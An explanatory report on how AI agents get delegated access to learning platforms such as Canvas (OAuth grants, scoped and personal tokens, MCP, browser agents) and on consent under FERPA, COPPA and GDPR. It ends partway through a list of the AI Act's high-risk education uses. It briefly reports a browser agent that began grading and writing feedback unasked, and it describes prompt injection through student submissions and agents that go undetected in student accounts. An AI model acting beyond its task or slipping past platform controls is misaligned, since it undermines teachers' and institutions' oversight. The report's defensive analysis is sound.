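# Delegated authorization, consent and human approval for AI agents in educational software

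## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for someone in a learning platform?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions in other software, whereas a chatbot only writes text. A learning platform (or learning management system) is the software a school or university uses to run its courses, such as Canvas, Blackboard or Moodle. Agents now work inside these platforms with access that belongs to a teacher, student or administrator. The person or institution an agent acts for is called its principal.

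A teacher who has been ill for a week might ask an agent to postpone every remaining due date in her course by seven days. She could do this herself. UNC Charlotte's *September 2025* (2025) explains that Canvas lets instructors change due dates and availability dates (which control when students can open the work) for many assignments at once, including separate dates for particular sections, groups or single students. Her request therefore leaves some decisions unstated, such as whether a student who already has a ten-day extension gets seven more days, and whether an assignment that closes on Friday but is now due the following Tuesday should close later too. She would see these questions on the screen if she changed the dates by hand, but an agent has to ask her or guess.

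An agent changes the course itself, whereas a chatbot would answer the same request with a list of new dates or directions for where to click, leaving the teacher to make the changes. In *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, from Canvas's maker, Instructure, an early user of the platform's built-in agent says it can reach over 500 API endpoints, the points at which a program can read or change Canvas data, and uses them to act as well as to look things up. Instructure often uses moving deadlines as an example, and its *IgniteAI Agent Now Available for Instructors in the U.S. and Latin America* presents extending them "across multiple modules" as a typical use. Yet Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do* rules out, for now, multi-step operations across large sets of content in a single request. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the teacher might have to try the request to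 find out whether her course is too large.

Due dates are among the less sensitive things in a course. The abilities listed in Instructure's *Announcing IgniteAI Agent Availability for Admins* involve assignments and quizzes, but also students' progress and performance data, groups, messages, submissions and grades. A user's access to these depends on their role, the set of permissions that the platform gives to a kind of user such as a student, teacher or administrator. A single permission tends to cover several actions. According to Instructure's *Manage Course Content*, the permission to add course content also lets a user copy items into another course and share them with other users. An agent that uses a teacher's whole role to change fourteen due dates therefore also gets every other permission in that role.

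### How an agent gets in

A platform's maker can build an agent into it, as Instructure did with IgniteAI Agent. The institution first decides whether to allow the agent. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes* (2026) describe an account-level switch for administrators, a second switch for teachers that appears only when the first is on, and a permission attached to the role. When teachers first open the agent, they choose whether to keep or hide it. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Canvas IgniteAI* reports that free access to the premium AI features ended for US institutions on July 31, 2026, and that Canvas now comes in three tiers, so what teachers can switch on depends partly on what their institution has bought.

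Instructure runs both the agent and the platform, so it is well placed to tell the agent's actions from the teacher's, but schools may not see all of that information. Instructure's *How do I view my conversation history in IgniteAI Agent* shows teachers how to review and delete their conversations with the agent, so the chat history is a poor substitute for an institutional record.

An assistant made by another company can connect to the platform from outside with an access token, a digital credential that lets a program use an account without its password. The token may carry scopes, which limit the program to stated actions, such as reading assignments but not changing them. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, compare this to a person letting a calendar application read her calendar. The account holder grants the access, within what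 the platform and the institution permit. The assistant may find the platform's functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

How much a learning platform can record about a connected assistant depends on how carefully someone has built the connection. Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, written by the information security office of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, give the fullest account of what a university would want. They call for a separate MCP layer for agents, with a log of who authorized the access, for how long, which agent was involved and what it did. They give the hypothetical example of the school's managed ChatGPT reaching Canvas through such a layer. A token alone guarantees much less. If the platform ties it only to the teacher, the log will identify the teacher but not the agent.

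A browser agent needs no integration with the platform. It operates websites through a browser, often one where the user is already logged in, and reads and clicks as the user would. Only the user grants it access, and the platform never gets an access request it could refuse. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) says that agents do not show up as separate users, that most of their activity is indistinguishable from a student's, and that no platform maker working alone can reliably detect or block them. Blackboard wants agent makers to add a cryptographic signature to every web request an agent sends so that platforms can recognize it. In *Yes, You Can Detect AI Agents in Your LMS*, Cursive, which sells a product for checking that the right student did the work, disputes Blackboard's conclusion about detection but concedes that standard platform logs are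 not enough to distinguish a student from an agent in the student's account.

Wharton distinguishes an agent that augments the user from one that imitates her. These are usually called delegation, in which a person gives an agent part of their own authority and the agent remains identifiable as an agent, and impersonation, in which the agent uses a person's account and the platform records only the person. Under South and colleagues' test for this difference, an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. A browser agent in the teacher's account fails the first part of this test, so the platform cannot check whether the agent has permission for the action.

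### Four things that "permission" can mean

Suppose the teacher's agent has worked out the new dates and is ready to change them. Whether it has permission is really several questions.

Authentication confirms identity. In this case, it would show that the request comes from the teacher's account and, where the platform supports it, which agent sent it. After one login, anything running in the same browser can use that session, so Wharton suggests that systems with sensitive data require users to log in again before entering. Authorization is the technical decision that an identified user or program may perform a given action, in this case changing due dates in this course.

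Consent means that someone entitled to do so agrees to a use of data or authority. The teacher consents when she lets the agent work under her name. But an agent that reads the list of individual extensions also handles facts about students, a few of which may hint at an illness or disability, and it is far from clear that her consent covers those facts. Approval applies to a particular change. At an approval step, the agent shows her the fourteen new dates and waits for her to accept, change or reject them.

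People often confuse consent with approval. Wharton defines "human-in-the-loop" as a process in which the agent "asks for consent" before selected actions, which this report calls approval. The difference matters because a teacher can consent in September and approve no individual actions for the rest of the year. She can also approve forty changes one by one without knowing that student data is going to an outside company.

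A student, rather than a teacher, might let a browser agent into her Canvas account. Authentication succeeds because the agent uses her login, and she has consented to the use of her account. The platform's authorization check also passes, but only because it checks the student's permissions, and she is allowed to submit work. Nobody with authority over the platform has decided anything about the agent. Wharton's proposed policy wording, which is not an adopted rule, would close this gap by prohibiting agents from using a Penn login session, even if the account holder consents.

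The same gap arose in a US lawsuit over shopping. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that can shop in a customer's logged-in account. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the agent from the site, finding strong evidence that it entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. According to the Harvard law publication JOLT Digest, the judge's reasoning rested on a sharp distinction between user consent and platform authorization.

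On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking statute because the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, and the agent is "a tool, not a person". In September the court left that ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The suit continues, and Eslinger (2026) reported on December 1, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that a judge had trimmed Amazon's amended complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed.

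National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* reads the appeal narrowly, not as a finding that the user's permission is enough. The decision depended on the word "access" and on how Comet works, with the user's own browser communicating with Amazon, and it leaves Amazon free to regulate agents through its terms of service. The case settles nothing directly about student accounts, but its reasoning leaves room for a school to prohibit by rule what the anti-hacking statute may not cover. That reasoning also fits Wharton's working assumption that users are responsible for whatever their agents do.

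An agent can act without the user's approval even when the user's account has permission for the action. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* collects demonstrations of agents working in Canvas. It also repeats, without vouching for it, one account that Comet logged in and started grading and writing feedback though nobody had asked it to. If this happened in a teacher's account, the platform had no reason to block it, because teachers are allowed to grade.

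### Whose authority is it?

A teacher's approval is not always enough for an agent to make a change in Canvas, because the institution may have locked the setting. A commenter on the Canvas Community forum describes an institution that has locked the dates on which courses open and close, so that every course runs within the official term. The commenter wants teachers to keep control of the due dates within the term. If the last assignment there fell after the end of term and an agent proposed keeping the course open for another week, the teacher could approve the proposal, but Canvas would still block the change.

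The teacher's authority over the dates is therefore delegated by the institution, which sets the rules within which she runs the course. Wharton concludes that an agent's access must be a subset of the delegating user's access and should end when that user loses hers. The system that holds the data must also be able to refuse agents outright, so in some systems a teacher cannot delegate any access.

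Students hold a different kind of authority. A teacher may change when an essay is due but has no right to let an agent rewrite it under the student's name, because the essay is the student's own work. If the student is a child, a parent may be the one entitled to decide about the child's data. When a college offers students an assistant, the authority of several people is involved at once. Instructure (2026) announced a study coach, Project Athena, that connects to a student's Canvas account and draws on the course material there. The company said that Hinds Community College in Mississippi would provide it to all 7,000 of its students. The college decides to offer the coach, the coach gets access through the student's account, and much of what it reads is presumably teachers' work.

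Schools only partly control what agents can do in student accounts. Foothill College, in California, has recommended a joint request to Instructure to keep outside agents out of these accounts, whether they connect through browser automation or through OAuth, a standard commonly used to issue access tokens. The request suggests that a college can't do this well alone. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills says it makes no sense to leave the problem to individual teachers, and points out that AI companies could instruct their agents not to complete work in student accounts, or label the agents so that platforms could block them.

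### What human control requires

In this report, human control means that the people with authority over a matter can limit, see, stop and reverse what an agent does in that matter.

A limit on an agent has to hold even when the agent makes mistakes. A teacher can type "change only the dates and leave the grades alone", but South and colleagues warn that prompts are an unreliable way to restrict an agent. One reason is prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text it reads, perhaps in a student's submission, for an instruction. A permission that covers only due dates still applies however the agent interprets that text.

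Seeing what an agent did requires a record that separates its actions from the teacher's. Wharton proposes matching the logs of the agent, the MCP layer and the platform, and treating any request that appears only in the platform's log as unapproved agent access. This works for traffic the platform can recognize as an agent's. But a browser agent's clicks and a person's clicks both appear only in the platform's log, so matching logs can't distinguish them. Wharton acknowledges that no detection method is foolproof.

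One crude way to stop Instructure's agent is to refresh or leave the page, since it cannot continue a task after that. Instructure lists this among the things the agent cannot do yet, so if the company lifts the limitation, teachers will need another way to stop it. Stopping halfway might also leave the teacher with seven assignments on the new schedule and seven on the old one. Revocation, the withdrawal of access granted earlier, has the same shortcoming, since it prevents further changes but does not undo those already made.

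To reverse the change, someone needs to know the old dates, including any individual extensions. Even then, students may have seen the new dates and rearranged their week. If the agent also messages the class about the new schedule, that message is even harder to take back. The teacher can send a correction, but two hundred students may already have read the first version, so approval has to come before the agent sends it.

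## How is limited access handed to an agent?

An outside assistant that connects directly to Canvas needs an access token for the teacher's account. It can request one from Canvas, which then asks the teacher whether she agrees, or the teacher can create a personal token in her settings and paste it into the assistant. Universities have much more control over the assistant when it has to request the token from Canvas.

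### An OAuth grant, step by step

An assistant asks for a token through OAuth 2.0, the version of the OAuth standard that Canvas uses. According to Instructure's *OAuth2*, before any teacher can act, a university administrator has to issue the assistant a developer key, which consists of an application ID and a secret that the application should never share. The administrator can also attach scopes to the key. According to Instructure's *Developer Keys*, every Canvas endpoint has its own scope, so permission to list a course's assignments is separate from permission to change them.

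The teacher first clicks a button in the assistant to connect it to Canvas. The assistant sends her browser to Canvas with its own ID and a list of the scopes it is requesting, which must already be on the developer key. She logs in to Canvas as usual, so the assistant never handles her password. Canvas then shows a consent screen, which she can accept or refuse. Some institutions had written scripts that accepted automatically when an outside tool opened in Canvas. Instructure stopped this in May 2026 after a security incident, and users now have to go through the screen themselves (Instructure, 2026).

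If the teacher accepts, Canvas sends her browser back to the assistant with a code that works only once. The assistant sends this code to Canvas with the application's ID and secret, and Canvas returns an access token. Someone who intercepted the code would therefore also need the secret to get a token.

From then on, the assistant attaches the token to every request. Each time, Canvas checks that the university still has the developer key switched on and that the key has the scope for that endpoint. It returns an error if either check fails. The teacher's own permissions apply too, so even with a scope for changing grades, the assistant can't change them if the teacher isn't allowed to.

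The access token expires after an hour, but Canvas also issues a refresh token, which the assistant can use repeatedly to get new access tokens without asking the teacher again. An assistant she connected for one afternoon's work in September may still have access in December.

The assistant can delete its own token, and several people can also revoke its access. The teacher can look through her settings, where Instructure shows the purpose, expiry date and last use of each token. Administrators with the right permission can delete other users' tokens, according to Instructure. They can also switch off the developer key, which stops the assistant for everyone at the university.

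Administrators can change a key's scopes after teachers have consented. If an administrator removes a scope, Canvas invalidates every token issued under the key, and the assistant has to request new ones. Adding a scope does not widen existing tokens. But if the administrator turns off scope enforcement, which is on by default for new keys, existing tokens keep working and can reach everything their users can. An assistant that a teacher allowed to read her assignments might then be able to change her students' grades without her seeing a second consent screen.

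A company that sells to many universities may not want a separate key from each. Instructure can issue it a global key, which each university then switches on or off. Only Instructure's employees can change a global key's scopes, so a university that finds them too broad has to refuse the key or arrange its own. Instructure's *Administrative guidelines for managing Inherited Developer Keys* requires scopes on new global keys and asks vendors to justify those scopes. Instructure leaves auditing the application's security and privacy to the universities.

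### Personal tokens

A personal token skips most of this procedure. The teacher generates and copies it, and Canvas never shows her a screen that names the application asking for access. She must enter a purpose, a requirement Instructure announced in *Strengthening Security in Canvas* (AlexisNast, 2025). But the purpose is only her own description, so she could give a token labelled "calendar" to an agent that edits courses.

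Instructure recommends manually created tokens for testing an application during development. Its API policy forbids developers from asking other users to generate a token and enter it into the developer's application. An assistant that tells teachers to paste in a token therefore appears to break the policy.

Universities commonly describe a personal token as carrying all of its owner's permissions. The University System of New Hampshire's *Canvas* warns that a token could let software, including AI agents, read and modify any data, courses and grades its user can access. The University of Missouri System's *UM Information Security justification for disabling Canvas API Tokens* objects that the tokens also bypass multi-factor login and cannot be restricted to only some of the owner's permissions.

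Instructure's current developer documentation, *Access Tokens*, includes a field for scopes on a personal token, but Canvas ignores the field unless the "enable scopes" option is on for its default developer key. With the option off, the token inherits all the user's permissions. A teacher therefore has no reason to assume that her token is limited unless her university tells her so. BYU-Idaho's *Canvas API Token Request Process*, for example, gives students read-only tokens, partly to prevent AI tools from making changes in Canvas.

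The rules on when Canvas tokens expire have tightened quickly. Instructure's *Canvas Deploy Notes* (2025) shows that in October 2025 teachers could still create tokens that never expired, while students' tokens could last 120 days. Tufts University's *Canvas Updates for Fall 2026* (2026) reports that since July 22, 2026, teachers' tokens expire after 90 days and students' after 30. The University of Minnesota calls the change abrupt and warns that it may disrupt custom scripts. Ohio State University's *CarmenCanvas* (2026) says Instructure sets the 90-day maximum and the university cannot change it.

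Ninety days is the maximum lifetime of a personal token. A teacher who creates one for a job that takes a few minutes could have it expire the next day. A personal token can therefore limit access to a shorter period than an OAuth grant, which the assistant can keep renewing.

Universities can add their own conditions. According to the University of Florida's *API Tokens*, faculty and staff can request a token, students cannot get one, and a teaching assistant needs approval from the instructor of the course in which the token will be used. The university says tokens follow the permissions of the user who generated them, so approval for one course does not by itself keep the token out of another course the assistant teaches.

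### What LTI and MCP cover

Many universities already connect outside tools to courses through Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI), a standard that lets a teacher place a tool, such as a publisher's quiz tool, inside a Canvas course. LTI's services let the tool get the class list and send grades back. According to Instructure, the tool requests its token for these services in its own name and signs the request with its own key, so the token does not represent any particular teacher.

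An LTI token works only where the tool has been deployed, and it gives access only to the tool's own gradebook entries. If a teacher adds the quiz tool to one course, the token works only in that course. If the university deploys the tool everywhere, the limit is presumably much looser. In both cases, the tool can't use LTI to change the due dates of essays and problem sets that were never part of it. For that, it needs access to the Canvas API through the OAuth grant described above.

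The assistant can reach Canvas through an MCP server, a program that offers it actions such as "change a due date" and passes its requests on to Canvas. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, ed., 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, reports that MCP began with no authentication and that its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1. This updated version of OAuth requires a protection called PKCE, which makes an application that exchanges a code for a token prove that it began the request.

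That grant only gives the assistant access to the MCP server. The server then has to log in to Canvas, and as of October 2025 MCP had no full standard for this second login, so developers often built their own. A university could therefore carefully limit the assistant's connection to the server while the server used a token with all of the teacher's permissions. Only the server's own code would then limit the assistant to a few actions.

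MCP also let applications register with a server automatically. South's paper calls this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous applications. Canvas avoids the problem for its own API by having an administrator or Instructure issue each key, but this makes each new assistant more work to add.

### Six due dates in one course

Suppose a teacher has four courses with fourteen assignments each, and she wants an agent to postpone six due dates in her history course by a week. Canvas has a bulk update endpoint that does almost exactly this. It changes the due dates and availability dates of several assignments in a course at once, and it has its own scope. The general scope for editing an assignment would be a poor choice because it also lets the agent change the assignment's name and point value. Instructure's *Learning Object Dates* describes a third option, a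 scope for changing the dates of one assignment at a time.

The administrator can therefore limit the agent to changing dates, but not to the history course. All three scopes have the placeholder `:course_id` in place of a course number, and it stands for any course. Canvas's scopes separate reading from writing, and dates from rubrics, but not one course from another.

The agent's effective authority is whatever remains when all the limits apply together:

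E = R ∩ S ∩ I ∩ T

Here R is the set of actions the teacher's role allows, S is the set the token's scopes allow, I is the set the institution's rules allow, and T is the set the task requires. Their intersection, written with the symbol ∩, contains only the actions that belong to all four sets.

R includes changing the dates of all 56 assignments, grading, messaging and everything else in the teacher's role. If the token's scopes allow no changes except bulk date changes, R ∩ S still includes changing all 56 assignments' dates, but not grading or messaging. Instructure notes that closed grading periods may prevent a user from editing an assignment. If the institution has closed the grading period for one of the four courses, adding I reduces the number of assignments to 42, and adding the task reduces it to six.

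Canvas can enforce the role, the scopes and any institutional rules that someone has turned into settings. A written policy that isn't a setting also belongs in I, but Canvas cannot enforce it. The token also does not include the task, so the agent can change the dates of 42 assignments when the teacher asked for only 6. Of the 36 extra assignments, 8 are in the history course and 28 are in two courses she never mentioned.

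| What limits the agent | Assignments whose dates it can change | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| A personal token without scopes | 42 | Everything else in the teacher's role |
| The scope for editing assignments | 42 | Other assignment settings, such as names and points |
| The scope for bulk date changes | 42 | Nothing |
| The bulk scope and a limit to the history course | 14 | Nothing |
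| The bulk scope and a list of the six assignments | 6 | Nothing |

Canvas's scopes cannot express the limits in the last two rows. Even the limit in the last row does not restrict which dates the agent can set. Canvas rejects a whole bulk update if any date in it is invalid, but it would accept a valid date in the wrong month.

Read access is just as hard to limit to one course. The agent has to see the current dates before it can change them, and the scope for listing assignments also works in all four courses. The agent might therefore see individual students' extensions in the three courses unrelated to the task.

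A narrow token can also cause mistakes. To see individual extensions in its list of assignments, the agent has to ask Canvas to include them. Instructure explains that Canvas ignores such requests from a scoped token unless the administrator has allowed them on the developer key. An agent that never sees the extensions may send only the new dates for the class, and the bulk update leaves any extension it does not mention unchanged. A student who had three extra days would then have to hand in the essay four days before everyone else, even though the agent had stayed within its permissions. The administrator can prevent this by allowing the agent to see the extensions, which is reasonable here, although the agent then reads more about individual students.

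An institution that wants a course limit could shrink R instead by creating a separate account for the agent, giving it a role that can do little besides edit assignments, and adding it only to the history course. In the comments on AlexisNast's post, Canvas administrators describe using separate accounts with custom roles to upload student records automatically. Setting this up for every teacher and every small task would be a lot of work, but it might suit an agent that looks after one large course all year.

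### Why the prompt cannot supply the missing limit

The teacher can tell the agent to change only the six dates in her history course, but that instruction can fail even without a prompt injection. If she teaches two sections of the course, the agent could confuse them and change the dates in the wrong one.

South and colleagues object to relying on such instructions partly because ordinary language is imprecise. One person or model may interpret "sensitive data" to include a list of extensions, while another may not. This problem doesn't arise when Canvas checks a token, because it only compares each request with the permissions.

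An agent can do its job well and still have permissions that are too broad. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend that tests of access control examine the unauthorized actions that remain possible as well as what the agent did. If the agent changed the six dates perfectly, it would get full marks on a test that checked only the result, even though it could have changed 36 other assignments.

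Another program can apply the limit that Canvas cannot. Zhou and Zhang survey several research systems that do this at different points. Progent checks an agent's proposed actions, including their details, against a set of rules. AgentBound restricts what an MCP server can do, and ceLLMate intercepts the requests that a browser agent sends to websites. For the due dates, a university could use an MCP server that rejects any request containing a course number other than the history course's.

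This works only if the agent can't bypass the server, so the Canvas token has to stay on the server. An agent that held the token could send its requests straight to Canvas. MiniScope, another system in the survey, keeps reusable credentials away from the agent for a similar reason. The server is also one more program for the university to maintain, and a mistake in its rules could let the agent into the wrong course, just as a broad token would.

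### Credentials that identify the agent

Even a perfectly limited token may leave it unclear who acted. Instructure's *Administrative guidelines for issuing Canvas Developer Keys* explains that once a user has agreed, an integration can make requests as if it were that user. Canvas's record of an OAuth token includes the application's name, which can help distinguish the integration from the user, but that field is empty for a personal token. If an administrator creates a token while acting as another user, the record also includes the administrator's identity. The record has no field for an AI agent that acts for a user.

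South's paper for the OpenID Foundation argues for "on-behalf-of" access, a form of delegation in which the agent proves what the user has allowed it to do. If the history dates turned out wrong, anyone checking the log could then see that a particular assistant had changed them for the teacher. Under impersonation, she might struggle to prove that she had not made the changes herself. The paper describes impersonation as common among current agents and as a cause of security risks and gaps in accountability.

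The earlier proposal by South and colleagues describes credentials that could support this. The teacher first logs in with an OpenID provider, a service that confirms her identity to other sites, and registers the agent there. Registration could happen automatically when she creates the agent. The proposal then relies on three separate credentials:

- The user ID token identifies the teacher, as it already does in many ordinary logins.
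- The agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token states that this teacher has authorized this agent. She signs it, and it refers to both of the other tokens. It can also include limits on the task, an expiry time and a way to revoke it.

Before granting the agent access, a learning platform would check that the three belong together. For the history course, the delegation token could name the six assignments and expire that evening, so that software could check the limits of the task. But the platform would have to understand and enforce those limits. If Canvas ignored them, the token would prove what the teacher had agreed to but would not stop the agent from doing more.

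Few teachers would want to write such limits in a formal language. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the teacher's ordinary request into exact rules, which she checks and corrects before they take effect. They recommend building these rules mainly around resources, such as files or courses, because software can list and check them reliably. Open-ended tasks are harder to define. "Tidy up my course" could involve almost any action in Canvas, and a rule strict enough to be safe might stop the agent from doing anything useful. South and colleagues do not establish how accurately a model can translate these requests. In the due-date example, a teacher could easily miss a wrong course number in the draft rule, so she would need to see the course's name.

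These designs build largely on standards already in use. Canvas supports OAuth 2.0 and LTI, which are both established, and the user ID token comes from OpenID Connect, an established login standard. MCP authorization is also in use but is newer, and Zhou and Zhang still call it an emerging standard with coarse scopes. The agent ID token and the delegation token are proposals, and Instructure's developer documentation describes no support for them.

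Instructure could add scopes for individual courses to its existing system without waiting for the proposals, because OAuth lets each platform decide what its scopes mean. According to South's paper, existing OAuth is adequate for simple cases in which a person uses an AI tool with her own accounts, and a task involving six due dates in one course seems to be such a case. The paper expresses less confidence in OAuth for agents that work for long periods without supervision, or across several organizations, where permission must also stay limited as one agent passes work to another.

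Browser agents are harder to limit. South's paper warns that they bypass all of the usual controls on API access, so none of the scopes apply to them. The teacher who approved a date-only token for one assistant may also be using a browser agent with all the permissions of her role.

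## Whose consent is needed, and which decisions must a person make?

Suppose a teacher wants help writing comments on the work of 30 pupils aged 12. She connects an outside assistant to the school's learning platform and clicks "Allow" on the consent screen, without anyone else at the school knowing. The assistant can now read the pupils' names, essays and marks, and the company that makes it processes them on its own servers.

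Her click doesn't determine whether the company may have the records, because they are about 30 other people, to whom the school has legal duties.

### Releasing pupils' records in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers US schools that receive money from the federal Department of Education. Its basic rule, reproduced in EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure*, requires a school to get signed and dated written consent from a parent or "eligible student" before disclosing identifiable information from the student's education records. The consent must specify the records, the purpose of the disclosure and the recipient. Students become eligible at 18 or when they enter college, so for these 12-year-olds the right to consent belongs to their parents.

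FERPA allows electronic signatures if they identify and authenticate the person consenting. A click can therefore be valid written consent, but a parent of each child would have to give it.

Schools don't have to collect such signatures for every piece of software, because FERPA has an exception for school officials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a school can disclose records without consent to officials it has determined have legitimate educational interests. It can treat an outside company as a school official if the company performs a service that the school would otherwise use employees for, and the school directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records. The company must also follow FERPA's limits on using the records and passing them on, a condition already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015).

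The teacher's assistant probably meets the first condition, since schools pay people to comment on pupils' work. Direct control is much harder to establish. A school can hardly control how a company keeps pupils' essays if it doesn't know the company has them. The teacher may have accepted terms meant for individual customers, which could let the company change its practices without asking the school. If the company sends the essays to another firm that runs the language model, the school also has to account for that firm.

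This exception doesn't strictly require a formal contract. The Education Department's archived *Frequently Asked Questions* limits the written-agreement requirement to other exceptions, such as the one for research studies. But a school would probably struggle to demonstrate direct control without some written terms on deletion, security and permitted uses.

The school must also use reasonable methods to ensure that officials see only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. This is difficult in Canvas because the assistant's scopes would also cover pupils in the teacher's other classes. FERPA's regulations set no separate standard for an agent that chooses which records to open, so a school would have to justify the agent's access under rules written for employees and contractors.

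The teacher can therefore ask for the assistant, but the school decides whether to treat the company that makes it as a school official. If the company doesn't qualify, the school needs the parents' written consent or another exception. The pupils can't give FERPA consent themselves.

### Can a school consent for parents?

A second federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), applies to the company rather than the school. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. COPPA covers online services directed to children under 13, and services whose operators have actual knowledge that they collect personal information from these children. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires the company to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses that information. Parents can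 later review the information, have it deleted and stop further collection.

It is unclear whether COPPA covers the teacher's AI assistant. The FTC stresses that the rule covers information collected online from children. That would include questions a pupil typed to the assistant herself, but here the records come through the teacher's account. In a passage about age checks, the FTC says the rule doesn't cover information from a source other than the child, such as a reliable third-party platform. A company might argue that this also excludes essays it reads in Canvas. But children wrote those essays and submitted them online, and the FTC was not discussing agents that read pupils' work.

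If COPPA does apply, parents may not have to consent individually. FTC guidance, restated in the law firm Taft's *Simplifying Classroom Consent*, lets a school act as the parents' agent when a company provides an online program solely for the benefit of the students and the school system. The company may then presume that the school has obtained the parents' consent. This authority covers only educational purposes, so a school can't use it to agree to advertising.

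The guidance is less definite about who can consent for the school. An FTC staff text from 2014, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *COPPA FAQs Redline*, recommends "as a best practice" that the school or district decide, not the teacher. Student Privacy Compass' *COPPA 101 educators* (2017) treats it as an open legal question whether a teacher can consent on a parent's behalf or only leaders authorized to sign contracts can. FTC staff also expect companies to check that consent comes from a school and not, for example, from a child pretending to be a teacher. A click from a verified teacher account helps to rule out a child, but it doesn't establish that the school agreed.

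In January 2024, the FTC proposed a formal exception to the rule that would have let schools authorize the collection of pupils' data for educational purposes. It left this exception out of the amendments it adopted in 2025 because the Education Department was planning changes to FERPA that might conflict with it. The FTC continues to apply its existing guidance instead. The amendments changed the requirements on notice, security, retention and parental consent, and extended "personal information" to biometric and government-issued identifiers. They took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them.

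Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that this justification was "ridiculous" and that schools had consistently asked for the exception. Schools can still consent for parents in limited circumstances, but they rely on guidance that leaves it unclear whether an individual teacher can give that consent.

The FTC's 2023 case against Edmodo, which ran online classrooms, centered on the company's practice of leaving consent to teachers. Any teacher could sign up for the free version. According to the FTC, Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 children under 13 used its platform in 2020. Deep in its terms of service, Edmodo made schools and teachers "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA and told them to get written consent from every parent. Teachers could sign up without reading the terms. Those who did read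 them still couldn't learn exactly what data Edmodo collected, so they lacked the information to consent themselves or to ask parents.

Edmodo also used children's data to show advertisements, which required the parents' own consent. The FTC alleged that Edmodo had broken COPPA and that pushing its legal duties onto schools was an unfair trade practice. This was the first time the agency had alleged an unfair trade practice in a company's dealings with schools. The proposed order included a $6 million penalty, suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay, and required the company to delete any models or algorithms built with improperly collected data. Edmodo had already closed its US service. It settled, so the claims never went to trial.

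An assistant's terms might ask the teacher to promise that she is entitled to share her pupils' records. Where COPPA applies, the FTC's position in Edmodo suggests that the company can't escape its duties through such a promise. The school also can't escape its duties under FERPA by relying on the company's promises.

### Consent as a weak basis in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one of six, but it is poorly suited to most of what a school does, because it must be freely given and can be withdrawn at any time. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent should not be the legal basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organization, particularly where the organization is a public authority. State schools are public authorities and have this kind of power over their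 pupils.

Sweden's data protection authority applied this reasoning in 2019, when it fined the school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for testing facial recognition as a way to record attendance. The school had asked for consent, but the authority rejected it as a legal basis because of the imbalance between the school and its students. It also found facial recognition too intrusive for the purpose.

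A state school can usually rely instead on Article 6(1)(e), which covers processing necessary for a task carried out in the public interest, such as teaching or assessment. The school would still need to justify sending whole essays and marks to this particular company, and the teacher's convenience may not be enough. If the company handles the data on the school's behalf, Article 28 requires a contract that binds it to the school's instructions, which is stricter than FERPA's school-official exception. The teacher's click doesn't create that contract unless she has authority to sign for the school.

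Consent is more suitable for things a student can do without. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, gives the example of a school that wants to print students' photographs in a magazine. Students can make a genuine choice as long as they can refuse without being disadvantaged.

Under Article 8, when an online service is offered directly to a child and relies on consent, the child can consent alone from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by national law, which cannot be below 13. For anyone younger, a parent must give or authorize the consent. Article 8 is a poor fit for the teacher's assistant, because the teacher is its user and the service isn't offered to her pupils. It would matter if she told them to open their own accounts, but even then a parent's consent wouldn't be freely given if the homework depended on it.

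### Which decisions a person must make

If the assistant marks the essays as well as drafting comments, Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A mark that decides whether a pupil moves up a year would probably be significant enough, but a mark on one spelling test probably wouldn't.

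Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a school relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the pupil obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Under Recital 71, such decisions should not concern a child, although recitals aren't binding. Explicit consent is therefore a weak basis for fully automatic marking of 12-year-olds' work.

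The teacher might avoid Article 22 by making the final decision herself, but nominal approval isn't enough. European regulators expect the reviewer to consider the relevant information and to have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. If the assistant proposes 30 marks and the teacher accepts them all in a minute, a pupil could try the same argument against the school, though it is uncertain how far a ruling about credit extends to marking.

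The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through the purpose of the system. It permits "high-risk" uses of AI but attaches duties to them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out the four uses that the act lists in education:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to institutions and programs
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
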